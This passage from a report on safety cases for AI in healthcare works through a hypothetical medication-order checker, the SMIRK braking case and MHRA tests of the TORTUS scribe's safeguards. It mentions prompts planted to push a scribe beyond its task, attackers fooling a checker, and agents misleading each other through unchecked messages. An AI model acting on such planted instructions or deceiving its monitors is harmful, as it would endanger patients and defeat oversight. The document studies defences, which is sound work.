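Runtime assurance lets aircraft engineers use a component that they can't fully verify. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes the arrangement. A complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler monitor watches it. If the aircraft approaches a safety limit, a switch hands control to a recovery function that engineers trust. The Bureau of Indian Standards technical report also lists a supervision function with constraints as a way to control AI.

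In the hospital, the complex function would be the AI assistant and its checker. Conventional software would compare each order with a few limits:

- a dose ceiling for each drug, adjusted for age, weight and kidney function
- an allow-list of drugs for each ward
- a minimum interval between doses, such as a week for methotrexate in arthritis

When an order breaks a limit, the software holds it for a pharmacist, even if the checker has passed it. Programmers can prove that this software never releases an order above the maximum in its table. The proof holds for every wording, after every update to the language model, and against a thief who has learned to fool the checker. Trading firms put similar limits on the size of an order.

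The guarantee applies only to what the software checks. It depends on the table containing the right ceilings, the patient's recorded weight being correct, every order passing through the software, and the dispensary acting on the same fields that the software reads. If the interval field is set to weekly but the nurse reads "with breakfast" in a comment, the patient may still get methotrexate every day. The hospital can prevent this by requiring a number in the interval field and removing free-text instructions from the order.

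The fallback has to be safe too. Holding an order for an hour is usually harmless, but a patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline within minutes. The hospital therefore needs a faster route for emergencies, and orders that take this route don't get the same protection.

Some dangerous errors don't break any limit. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which treats itching, both come in 25 mg tablets. If the assistant confuses the names, the order is still for a permitted drug at a normal dose and interval. A rule that links each drug to a diagnosis would catch some of these errors, but not if the patient has both conditions. Software also can't easily tell when the assistant has left out a drug the patient needs.

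Limits may also remove fewer leaks than expected, because they tend to stop orders that are easy for the checker to catch. Suppose they stop 60% of dangerous orders, and the checker misses 0.2% of those and 2.2% of the rest, an average of 1%. The limits then reduce leaks only from about 18 a year to about 16. Yang found the same effect with an extra package of rules for cloud services. The package cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed.

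The hospital should still install the limits. The two errors they keep from getting through each year might be tenfold overdoses, and the evidence for the limits doesn't depend on how well the checker performed in a test.

### The three-layer proposal

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a safeguard at a single point can't make an AI agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care-home robot visits three residents and brings them water. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the carer's instructions and the home's policies before the robot moves. The second uses sensor data to check that conditions are within those approved for the robot, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's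 speed and force as it moves.

Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The first layer's guarantee supplies the second layer's assumption, and the second layer's guarantee supplies the third's. The chance that all three guarantees hold is:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2}$$

Here *p*<sub>2|1</sub> is the chance that the second guarantee holds, given that the first does. The formula doesn't assume independence. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857, so about one task in seven would break a guarantee.

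Each of these layers covers a different danger, so one can't make up for the failure of another. In a hospital, the first might check that a doctor has authority to prescribe a drug, the second that the dose suits the patient's latest kidney results, and the third that an infusion pump stays below its maximum rate. If the kidney results are wrong, the patient could receive an unsafe dose even when the pump works perfectly.

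If the hospital knows only how often each layer fails, it can add the three rates. If each layer fails on at most one order in a million, then at least one layer fails on at most three orders in a million, or at most about one a year among 365,000 orders. This holds however the failures overlap. Overlap reduces the number of patients affected, because three failures on the same order affect only one patient, but it does harm when two checkers are meant to back each other up.

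The argument that three layers are necessary has three premises:

- The system must settle whether a plan is permitted before acting on it.
- Nobody knows the state of the world until sensors report it.
- Nobody can certify a movement before it happens.

These premises suit a robot better than an order for tablets, because the order involves no movement for the third layer to control. The conclusion is also hard to refute, since a single component that performs the three checks in turn counts as a hidden three-layer design.

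One of the published formulas for the minimum probability of safety is wrong. It adds the chances that pairs of layers fail together. In the worked example it gives a minimum of 0.830, but the exact probability calculated from the same figures is lower, at 0.826.

Bensalem and colleagues describe three main open problems. Developers would have to estimate the probabilities from records in which each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so the usual formulas for independent tests don't apply. The contracts also need to weaken gradually as conditions change, which requires a way to measure how far one plan's meaning is from another's. Finally, agents that work together can mislead each other through messages that none of the layers check. The proposal can help a hospital organize its claims now, but it won't supply the probabilities until researchers solve these problems.

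### Human review has a miss rate too

Many designs send doubtful cases to a person and count them as caught. One model in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those answers count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The true figure depends on the reviewer's own miss rate, *h*:

$$q = 1.4\% + 8.4\% \times h$$

If the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, the system misses 2.3%. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, the system would miss 8.7%, so human review would achieve very little. A pharmacist who checks doses for a living should do much better, but the hospital has to measure that pharmacist's miss rate.

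Pharmacists may also rely too much on the checker. If they see its verdict before they read the order, its mistake can lead them to make the same one. Suppose pharmacists miss 5% of dangerous orders on their own, but 30% when the screen shows that the checker has passed the order. If the checker misses 1%, then 5.5 dangerous orders a year get past both, instead of 0.9.

The hospital could hide the checker's verdict until the pharmacist has decided, at least for high-risk drugs. It could also measure over-reliance by adding 100 dangerous test orders a year to the pharmacists' work, each marked as passed by the checker. If pharmacists caught 90 of them, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that they miss at most about 16% of such orders. The ordering software would have to keep every test order from reaching a patient.

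### How much credit the checker needs

The table below gives the highest miss probability the checker can have for the hospital to average no more than one leak a year. It uses the invented figures from this section and assumes the limits stop 60% of dangerous orders without fail. In the rows with limits, the checker's tests must consist of orders the limits can't stop, which are probably harder than average. The number of clean tests applies only to the checker, at 95% confidence, so the hospital needs further evidence for the last column.

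| Design | Highest miss probability for the checker | Clean tests | What else the hospital must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 1 in 1,825 | 5,470 | – |
| Same checker called twice | 1 in 1,480 per call | 4,430 | The second call catches 19% of the first call's misses |
| Two checkers | 1 in 910 each | 2,730 each | Each catches half of the other's misses |
| Limits, then checker | 1 in 730 | 2,190 | The limits are correct and no order bypasses them |
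| Limits, checker, and a pharmacist who approves almost everything | 1 in 630 | 1,890 | The same, and the pharmacist catches 14% of the checker's misses |
| Limits, checker, and an attentive pharmacist | 1 in 73 | 220 | The same, and the pharmacist catches 90% of the checker's misses |
| Other checks meet the target without the model (usage level C) | No limit | None | The checker doesn't make the other checks less careful |

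## Building the argument and testing it for gaps

The hospital now has a target, a test plan, fixed limits and a way to monitor the checker. An assurance case has to connect these so that an assessor can follow the reasoning from a dangerous order to a test result and see where it might fail. Researchers at the University of York have written a method for doing this with trained models, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS).

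### From hazards to deployment

AMLAS has six stages, and developers end each one with an argument that its results are good enough. The stages involve 34 items of evidence, such as specifications, datasets and test logs.

| Stage | What developers have to show | Medication checker |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards the model can contribute to | A dangerous order passes, or an urgent order waits too long |
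| Safety requirements | Measurable limits that follow from the hazards | At most 1 miss in 730 dangerous orders, and at most 2% of harmless orders blocked |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Orders from the hospital's own wards, with all rewordings of an order kept in the same dataset |
| Learning | The model meets the requirements on the developers' own test data | Developers choose the prompt and threshold |
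| Verification | The model meets them on data that played no part in development | Independent pharmacists run 2,190 new dangerous orders |
| Deployment | The whole system is safe with the model in it | The checker runs silently for a month before it may block anything |

The limit of 1 in 730 comes from the design in which fixed limits stop 60% of the 1,825 dangerous orders each year, leaving 730 for the checker.

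Working in this order lets developers adjust the training to address a hazard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes, and the model's share fell to 8%.

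### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and presents the result in full. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network judges whether the object resembles anything in the training data. SMIRK brakes only if it does and the object also passes a few simple rules, such as one requiring pedestrians to be on the ground.

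The second network is the guard, which is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. The developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses and can do nothing about ghost braking. Unlike the medication checker, this guard makes the system do less when it raises a false alarm. If it rejects a real pedestrian as unfamiliar, the car doesn't brake.

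The table gives the main requirements and the results on the verification data, which engineers from a separate company tested.

| Requirement | Limit | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
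| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the guard, SMIRK exceeded the limit on false detections. The guard cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972, or about nine extra misses for each false detection it removed.

The verification data contained three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. All the extra misses were within 50 m of the car. Borg and colleagues examined the child's results in detail because they considered children the most troublesome group, but they did not do the same for the construction worker.

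The last row of the table shows a gap in the argument itself. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in at most one image. With the guard on, SMIRK missed a pedestrian in more than one image in 2.3% of sequences, above the 1% that the requirement allows. But the test used a limit of 3%, and the developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

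### What SMIRK left unproved

SMIRK's developers took the table's 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance, checked that it worked in their simulator, and adapted other limits from earlier research. They didn't derive the limits from a tolerable number of accidents, so meeting them doesn't show how often SMIRK would hit someone. The hospital's limit of 1 in 730 at least follows from a stated number of leaks.

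The verification data also provides less evidence than you would expect from 208,884 images, because they came from films of three people and two geometric shapes. Another image of the same construction worker adds little, as with 20 rewordings of one medication order.

In 25 complete driving scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and SMIRK barely slowed down before the impact. In 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, it never braked. The developers chose the scenarios to cover combinations of speed, distance and angle, so the results don't support a claim about how often SMIRK fails to brake in real driving. Even if the developers had drawn the scenarios at random from real driving, 25 successes would only support a claim that it fails to brake at most 11% of the time.

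The case covers only clear daylight on a country road, with no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian and no deliberate attacks. The developers switched the guard off for objects closer than 10 m because it was unreliable at that range, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of which company had done what. In a real safety case, an assessor would need those records to know whom to question.

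### Fitting the model into the hospital

AMLAS assumes that someone has already set the right safety requirements for the whole system. Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") to connect the model's case to everything around it. It has four parts:

- The ethical argument asks who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the trade-off is fair. The hospital might find that the checker misses more errors for patients whose notes are in another language.
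- The system argument covers hazards, staff, other equipment and what happens outside the intended conditions.
- The argument for a model with a specific purpose follows AMLAS.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers what it can do in any setting and how its developer tested it.

The system argument depends on how people actually work. Nurses in intensive care are supposed to wait for a written prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give a drug immediately, before writing the order. If the hospital's software blocks the release of a drug until an electronic order has been checked, it could delay urgent treatment. If staff bypass the software, those orders never reach the checker. Developers who only read the official procedure would miss both problems.

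The fourth part is difficult for a hospital that buys its model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a trial involving a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide one.

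### The medication checker's case

The hospital's top claim is that, on average, at most one dangerous order drafted by the assistant reaches a patient each year. Five main claims support it, each resting on more specific claims. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Main claim | Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital knows which orders are dangerous | The definition covers every drug on the wards | Pharmacists' review, incident reports | Judgement |
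| | The hospital knows how orders reach patients | Observation on the wards, including emergencies | Judgement |
| 2. The fixed limits leave at most 730 dangerous orders a year | The software stops every order that breaks a limit | Formal proof | Design |
| | The limits are right | Two pharmacists check each entry separately | Judgement |
| | The limits stop at least 60% of dangerous orders | They stopped 140 of 200 in a random sample | Statistics |
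| 3. The checker misses at most 1 in 730 of the rest | The test orders resemble real ones | Comparison of drugs, wards and wording | Judgement |
| | The labels on the test orders are right | Two pharmacists label each order separately | Judgement |
| | The checker has a low enough miss probability on such orders | No misses in 2,190 tests | Statistics |
| 4. Blocked dangerous orders don't reach patients | The software holds every blocked order, even if the checker times out | Proof and fault tests | Design |
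| | Pharmacists recognize the danger | Test orders hidden in their daily work | Statistics |
| 5. The evidence still applies | The tested checker is the one in service | File hash and nightly replay | Design |
| | Unfamiliar orders go to a pharmacist | A rule for new drugs and languages | Design |

Only three of the twelve supporting claims are statistical. Five rest on judgement, and the statistical claims depend on several of those five. For example, if the definition of a dangerous order is wrong, the 2,190 tests measure the wrong thing.

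### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

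Each of the hospital's main claims has at least one serious defeater:

| Claim | Defeater | Kind | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The definition omits a newly discovered drug interaction | Rebutting | Review safety notices weekly and relabel the test orders |
| 2 | Nurses follow a comment field that the limits don't read | Undercutting | Remove free-text instructions from orders |
| 3 | The pharmacists who labelled the test orders overlooked the subtlest errors | Undermining | Narrow the claim, as explained below |
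| 4 | Pharmacists release 1 in 500 blocked dangerous orders by mistake | Rebutting | Require a second signature |
| 5 | Doctors start to request complicated combinations of familiar drugs | Undercutting | Compare the mix of orders with the test every month |

The fourth defeater would make the case fail even if the checker were perfect. The limits and the checker together block about 1,825 dangerous orders a year, so a pharmacist error rate of 1 in 500 would let about 3.7 of them through. The hospital had allotted its whole allowance of one leak to the checker's misses, leaving none for the pharmacists' errors. A second signature would help, but the hospital would also need to set a stricter limit for the checker so that part of the allowance is left for the pharmacists.

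Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes defeaters central. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for authors to use mainly deductive arguments, in which the supporting claims together guarantee the claim above them, and to record the defeaters they have answered. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), authors first build a sound argument for the claim, then search for defeaters, and finally decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

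*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. If a reviewer raises the third defeater, the hospital can still rely on its proof that the software enforces the limits, but it can no longer claim one leak a year.

The reviewer suspects that 2% of the dangerous orders that reach the checker are so subtle that pharmacists label them harmless, which would leave them out of the test. About 15 of these orders would reach the checker each year, and if it missed half of them, about seven would reach patients. To rule this out by sampling, experts would have to re-examine about 1.1 million drafts, far more work than the original test. The hospital probably couldn't accept seven leaks as a remaining doubt when its target is one. It could instead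 narrow the top claim to dangerous orders that two pharmacists would recognize, and tell its board that the case doesn't cover the others.

### Why multiplying confidence numbers misleads

It is tempting to give each claim a confidence figure and multiply the figures up the tree. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of the five main claims, the product is 77%. That calculation is right only if the claims are independent. If *d* is the doubt about each claim, so that 95% confidence means a doubt of 5%, the chance that all the claims are true can be anywhere in this range:

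$$1-\sum_i d_i \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; 1-\max_i d_i$$

For the hospital, this is between 75% and 95%. The lower figure comes from adding up the doubts about each claim and subtracting the total from 100%. It holds however the claims depend on one another, so it is the safer figure to report.

The product also depends on how finely the authors divide the argument. If they give 95% to each of the twelve supporting claims instead, the product falls to 54%, although the checker hasn't changed. An author who wants a better number can merge claims, which makes the case vaguer, or raise each figure to 99%, which brings the product up to 89%. Adding up the doubts instead of multiplying doesn't solve this problem.

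Multiplication can also make a case look too strong. Suppose the hospital has two lines of evidence for claim 3, a test and a record of use elsewhere, and has a 10% doubt about each. Multiplying these gives a combined doubt of only 1%. But if both rely on the same definition of a dangerous order, and there is a 5% chance this definition is wrong, the combined doubt can't be less than 5%.

The figures mean different things. The 95% from a clean test means that a checker that fails its target has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% a pharmacist gives to the definition is a personal degree of belief. Multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. No probability can make up for a faulty step in the reasoning either. If the test orders all came from adult wards, even complete certainty about the results would not show how the checker performs on orders for children. Authors who use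 Assurance 2.0 therefore check that the argument is sound before they assign probabilities.

Another approach is to count resolved defeaters. If the hospital has resolved four of its five, it reports "4|5". This avoids false precision, but it treats all defeaters alike, even though the unresolved one might be the pharmacists' 3.7 leaks a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) still treated calculating confidence across a whole case as a research topic. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) still lists confidence measurement and the handling of remaining doubts among the weaknesses of Assurance 2.0.

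### Reusable templates

With a template, authors don't have to write an assurance case from scratch. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a library of templates for AI, based on a review of 112 studies. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. They combine these into four patterns for common problems: learning what a system can do only by testing it, judging risk when no one knows the right answers, keeping up with updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. They tried the approach on a government system that evaluates bids for contracts.

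Their library is broader than the earlier templates they compare it with, most of which suit only part of the hospital's problem:

| Template | What it helps to argue | Use for the medication checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability | A model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks | Little, since the danger is that the checker isn't capable enough |
| AI control | Measures around an AI agent keep it from causing harm | Some, for the assistant that drafts the orders |
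| Dynamic safety case | Claims stay linked to current measurements | Claim 5 |
| Autonomous systems | Requirements, hazards, monitors and learned sensors are adequate | Claims 1 to 4, with changes |
| Lee and colleagues' library | Several of these together | The whole case |

Templates can lead authors to choose the wrong claim. One of the five argument types is comparative, which suits claims such as "no worse than the present system". A checker could satisfy that claim and still leak far more than one order a year. The hospital therefore has to choose its top claim before looking for a template that fits.

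### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The standard warning about safety cases is the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues cite it to show how a safety case can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. They think this happens when organizations produce the document without adopting the way of thinking behind it.

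Confirmation bias could enter the hospital's safety case without anyone intending it. For example, the board could buy the checker in March and hire a consultant in May to write the case. By then everyone would want it to conclude that the checker is safe, so the consultant would collect evidence that supports the purchase. A well-organized tree of claims can make this bias harder to notice.

Assurance 2.0 tries to counter confirmation bias by making people look for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes using counterclaims and whole counter-cases. The hospital could pay a second team to argue that the checker leaks at least ten orders a year, and give it access to the same logs. This should work better than asking the original authors to criticize themselves, since they can choose defeaters they already know how to answer.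 Chen considers confirmation bias a problem even with Assurance 2.0.

Outside review is another remedy, but the length of many cases makes it difficult. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument in such a document may end up commenting on its presentation instead. They also usually know less about the system than its developers. Even after SMIRK's developers held workshops and formal inspections, the difference between the 1% requirement and the 3% test still appeared in their paper.

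Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and gave advice too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that people still have to refine the reviews. A hospital should be especially careful about using a language model to review another model's assurance case, because both models may overlook the same errors.

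Language models can also write safety cases. In the past, a good safety case showed that its authors understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold when AI writes the documents and companies are in a hurry. They propose that the person who makes the decision also sign a statement of what they personally understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, the hospital's medical director might have to predict how a new transplant clinic would affect the number of leaks. The researchers have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

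A more basic objection is that nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge that organizations adopt them because they seem sensible, not because of conclusive evidence. The hospital should therefore base any credit it gives the checker on the evidence in the safety case, not on the fact that one exists.

### Do AI companies neglect established safety engineering?

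Developers of advanced AI models often justify using safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power and aviation have long used them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this justification fails if the developers leave out the methods those industries use.

In established practice, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, and argues that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

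They also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. One influential 2024 proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified training goal is a recognized hazard, but it is unclear whether it counts under this approach before the expected damage reaches that level. Similarly, if the hospital counted only lethal orders as dangerous, it might ignore a fault that had so far caused only minor harm.

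Their third criticism is that some cases attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. An author might put "no misses in 2,190 tests" under "the checker is safe", which leaves out the assumption that the test orders resemble real ones.

Some researchers reject safety cases for a different reason. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, argues that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases that merely confirm a decision. Their answer describes good practice fairly, but it does little to reassure someone who expects commercial pressure to lead companies to write cases that merely confirm their decisions.

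Lee and colleagues offer the best reply for AI developers, although they weren't responding to this paper. A language model has no full specification, so developers discover much of what it can do only after training it and have to rely more on testing its behaviour. Some developers also plan for what happens after release. The example case for misuse safeguards, for instance, includes continued red-team attacks and a deadline for fixing problems.

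The criticism is strongest for the parts of a system that people design and has less force for the model itself. The hospital can study its wards, set dose limits and decide who may release a blocked order before it chooses a model, and no test of the model can replace that work. A careful record of how a supplier trained the model would help an assessor find likely weaknesses, but it wouldn't show whether the checker misses 1 order in 730 or 1 in 73. Feakins and colleagues' own example, a safety case for an advanced AI model, covers development, release and later monitoring. However, its evidence comes from published research rather than the records of a real system, so it shows how to arrange such a case but not whether a developer could complete one.

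## Medical devices and clinical software

Medical regulators routinely approve products that make mistakes. American law requires a "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective for its stated use, but the maker doesn't have to show that it never fails. A device counts as safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended.

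The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commonly judges diagnostic AI by its sensitivity (1 minus the miss probability) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate), along with their confidence intervals. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. In its trial, the software detected 87.2% of patients who had the disease (95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (88.3% to 92.7%).

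IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. Many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, so it could still find many cases that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A medication checker with the same sensitivity would let through about 234 dangerous orders a year.

### The checker as a risk control

Makers of medical devices manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. They list the hazards, estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risks that are too high. They first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also ranks warnings lowest.

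A checker that blocks dangerous orders is a protective measure, and the maker has to verify that each such measure is in place and works. A log of every order passing through the checker shows only that it is in place. To verify that it works, the maker needs the probability that it misses a dangerous order.

Guidance on ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then hurts someone. Suppose, as before, that about 18 of the hospital's dangerous orders each year are potentially deadly and the checker misses 10% of them. If one in five of the missed orders kills a patient, the hospital can expect a death about every three years. Without the checker, it could expect nearly four a year. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to choose one and justify it.

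### Software that developers assume will fail

Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, developers assume that software will fail and classify it by the harm its failure could contribute to. Class A software can't lead to an unacceptable risk, class B software could lead to a minor injury, and class C software could lead to death or serious injury.

If the checker is the last barrier before the patient, it belongs in class C, however low its miss probability. Class C requires the most thorough development records, including a detailed design for each unit of the software. Developers can write these designs for the code around a language model, but the model's weights have no units for a reviewer to compare with a design. A model bought from another company counts as software of unknown provenance, so the checker's maker has to specify what it needs from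 the model and review any published list of known faults. Language-model companies seldom publish a useful one.

Since 2015, developers classifying software have been able to take account of controls outside it, such as hardware, separate software or clinical procedures. The supplier of the drafting assistant could therefore name the checker as an outside control and argue that the assistant belongs in a lower class. The checker would remain in class C. A pharmacist who reads every order might justify a lower class for both, but the safety argument would then depend on how many errors the pharmacist catches.

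The current text of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. DIN published a correction to the German version in April, *Medical device software* (2026), which suggests that the text remains in use. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft of the second edition that merges classes B and C into a single, stricter level. The final draft is unlikely before 2028, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 Medical Software Changes*.

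### Where regulators already expect safety cases

For more than a decade, the FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into patients. It had found that many injuries came from design problems that makers could have corrected during development. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) allows probabilistic arguments in these cases, so a bound on a safeguard's miss probability would be acceptable in principle.

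The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and a record that links every hazardous situation to at least one tested control. Its reviewers compare the arguments with problems reported for pumps in use.

Many pumps have a library of dose limits much like the hospital's fixed limits. The FDA's list of hazards includes users bypassing these limits because they don't suit the treatment, and ignoring warnings because there are too many. A safety case for the checker should therefore treat frequent false alarms as a hazard.

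England requires safety cases for a much wider range of products. The maker of a health IT system writes a clinical safety case report under a standard called DCB0129, and the organization that deploys the system writes its own under DCB0160. Each keeps a hazard log and appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. For the medication checker, the supplier could report how the model performed in tests, while the hospital would have to show that its staff can't release a blocked order by accident.

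These duties don't depend on whether a product is a medical device. According to PharmiWeb, the NHS requires work under DCB0160 for AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance treats a scribe that only summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review as outside the device rules, so the safety case may be that product's main safety document.

### How language-model checks perform on clinical notes

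The AI Airlock is a British programme in which companies and the NHS test AI products with the regulator, the MHRA. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (MHRA, 2026) covers seven products tested between April 2025 and March 2026. One of them, TORTUS, is an AI scribe with two built-in safeguards. The Shell compares each part of a note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail screens the text clinicians type, to block instructions that would take the model beyond note-taking.

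MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the maker's own account of the tests. The company ran 100 simulated consultations and 580 real ones with each safeguard on and off. Every simulated consultation came with a planted prompt. A note counted as out of scope if it contained an unsupported statement that another language model flagged as potentially affecting a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision.

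| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes out of scope | Real notes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail | 42% | 30% |
| Shell | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell reduced the share of affected notes by 77% in the simulation and by 56% on real consultations. A supplier that had tested it only on simulated notes would have expected about half as many affected notes as actually remained.

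The evidence for the Context Guardrail is weaker. With this safeguard alone, the share of affected real notes fell from 39% to 30%, but the average share of out-of-scope text per note hardly changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. The company's statistical analysis found no significant effect in real use. The MHRA explains that real users weren't trying to manipulate the system. The simulated test had tried the guardrail on demands that real users rarely make.

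The study measured what the model added to the notes but not what it left out. A scribe that omits a penicillin allergy could do as much harm as one that invents a diagnosis. The results also depend on the judgement of the language model that graded the statements. The MHRA's programme found that such a grader isn't enough assurance on its own. It also found that developers shouldn't treat human review as a fixed control, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a product.

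TORTUS has published larger figures in *Hardening The Shell*, which reports a 92.7% reduction across 193,410 detected hallucinations (statements the model made up). The Shell corrected every detected problem in 81% of the affected consultations. These figures measure how well the Shell corrects the hallucinations the system detects. They exclude undetected ones, so they don't give the probability that the system misses a hallucination.

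The closest measurement for medication is still the English study of 277 patients' records, but it didn't test a check on new orders drafted by AI.

### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker update its product without a new application each time. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each could bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

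Britain intends to follow with its own provisions on change plans. Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* describes draft regulations that would bring British rules closer to EU law. According to the MHRA, the draft's provisions on change plans cover only devices that an outside body assesses, which excludes the lowest-risk class.

NHS England tried out such a plan in the Airlock with Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarizes hospital notes. Its developers replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the two models' summaries of artificial patient notes. The new summaries were more complete and concise, but harder to read. The developers had required that no measure become significantly worse, so the new model should have failed. They concluded instead that people need to interpret such results. That may be sensible for readability, but a regulator can approve changes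 in advance only if the maker will stick to the criteria. If the checker's plan allows no increase in misses, the maker shouldn't be able to excuse an increase by pointing to fewer false alarms.

The developers also tested whether their monitoring would detect a new disease. They added an invented one to the notes halfway through a four-week period, and the quality scores didn't change. The model could infer much of what it needed from the symptoms, and the language model that graded the summaries had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the developers removed almost everything except the name of the disease. A hospital that relies on similar scores might not notice that its checker has no information about a new drug.

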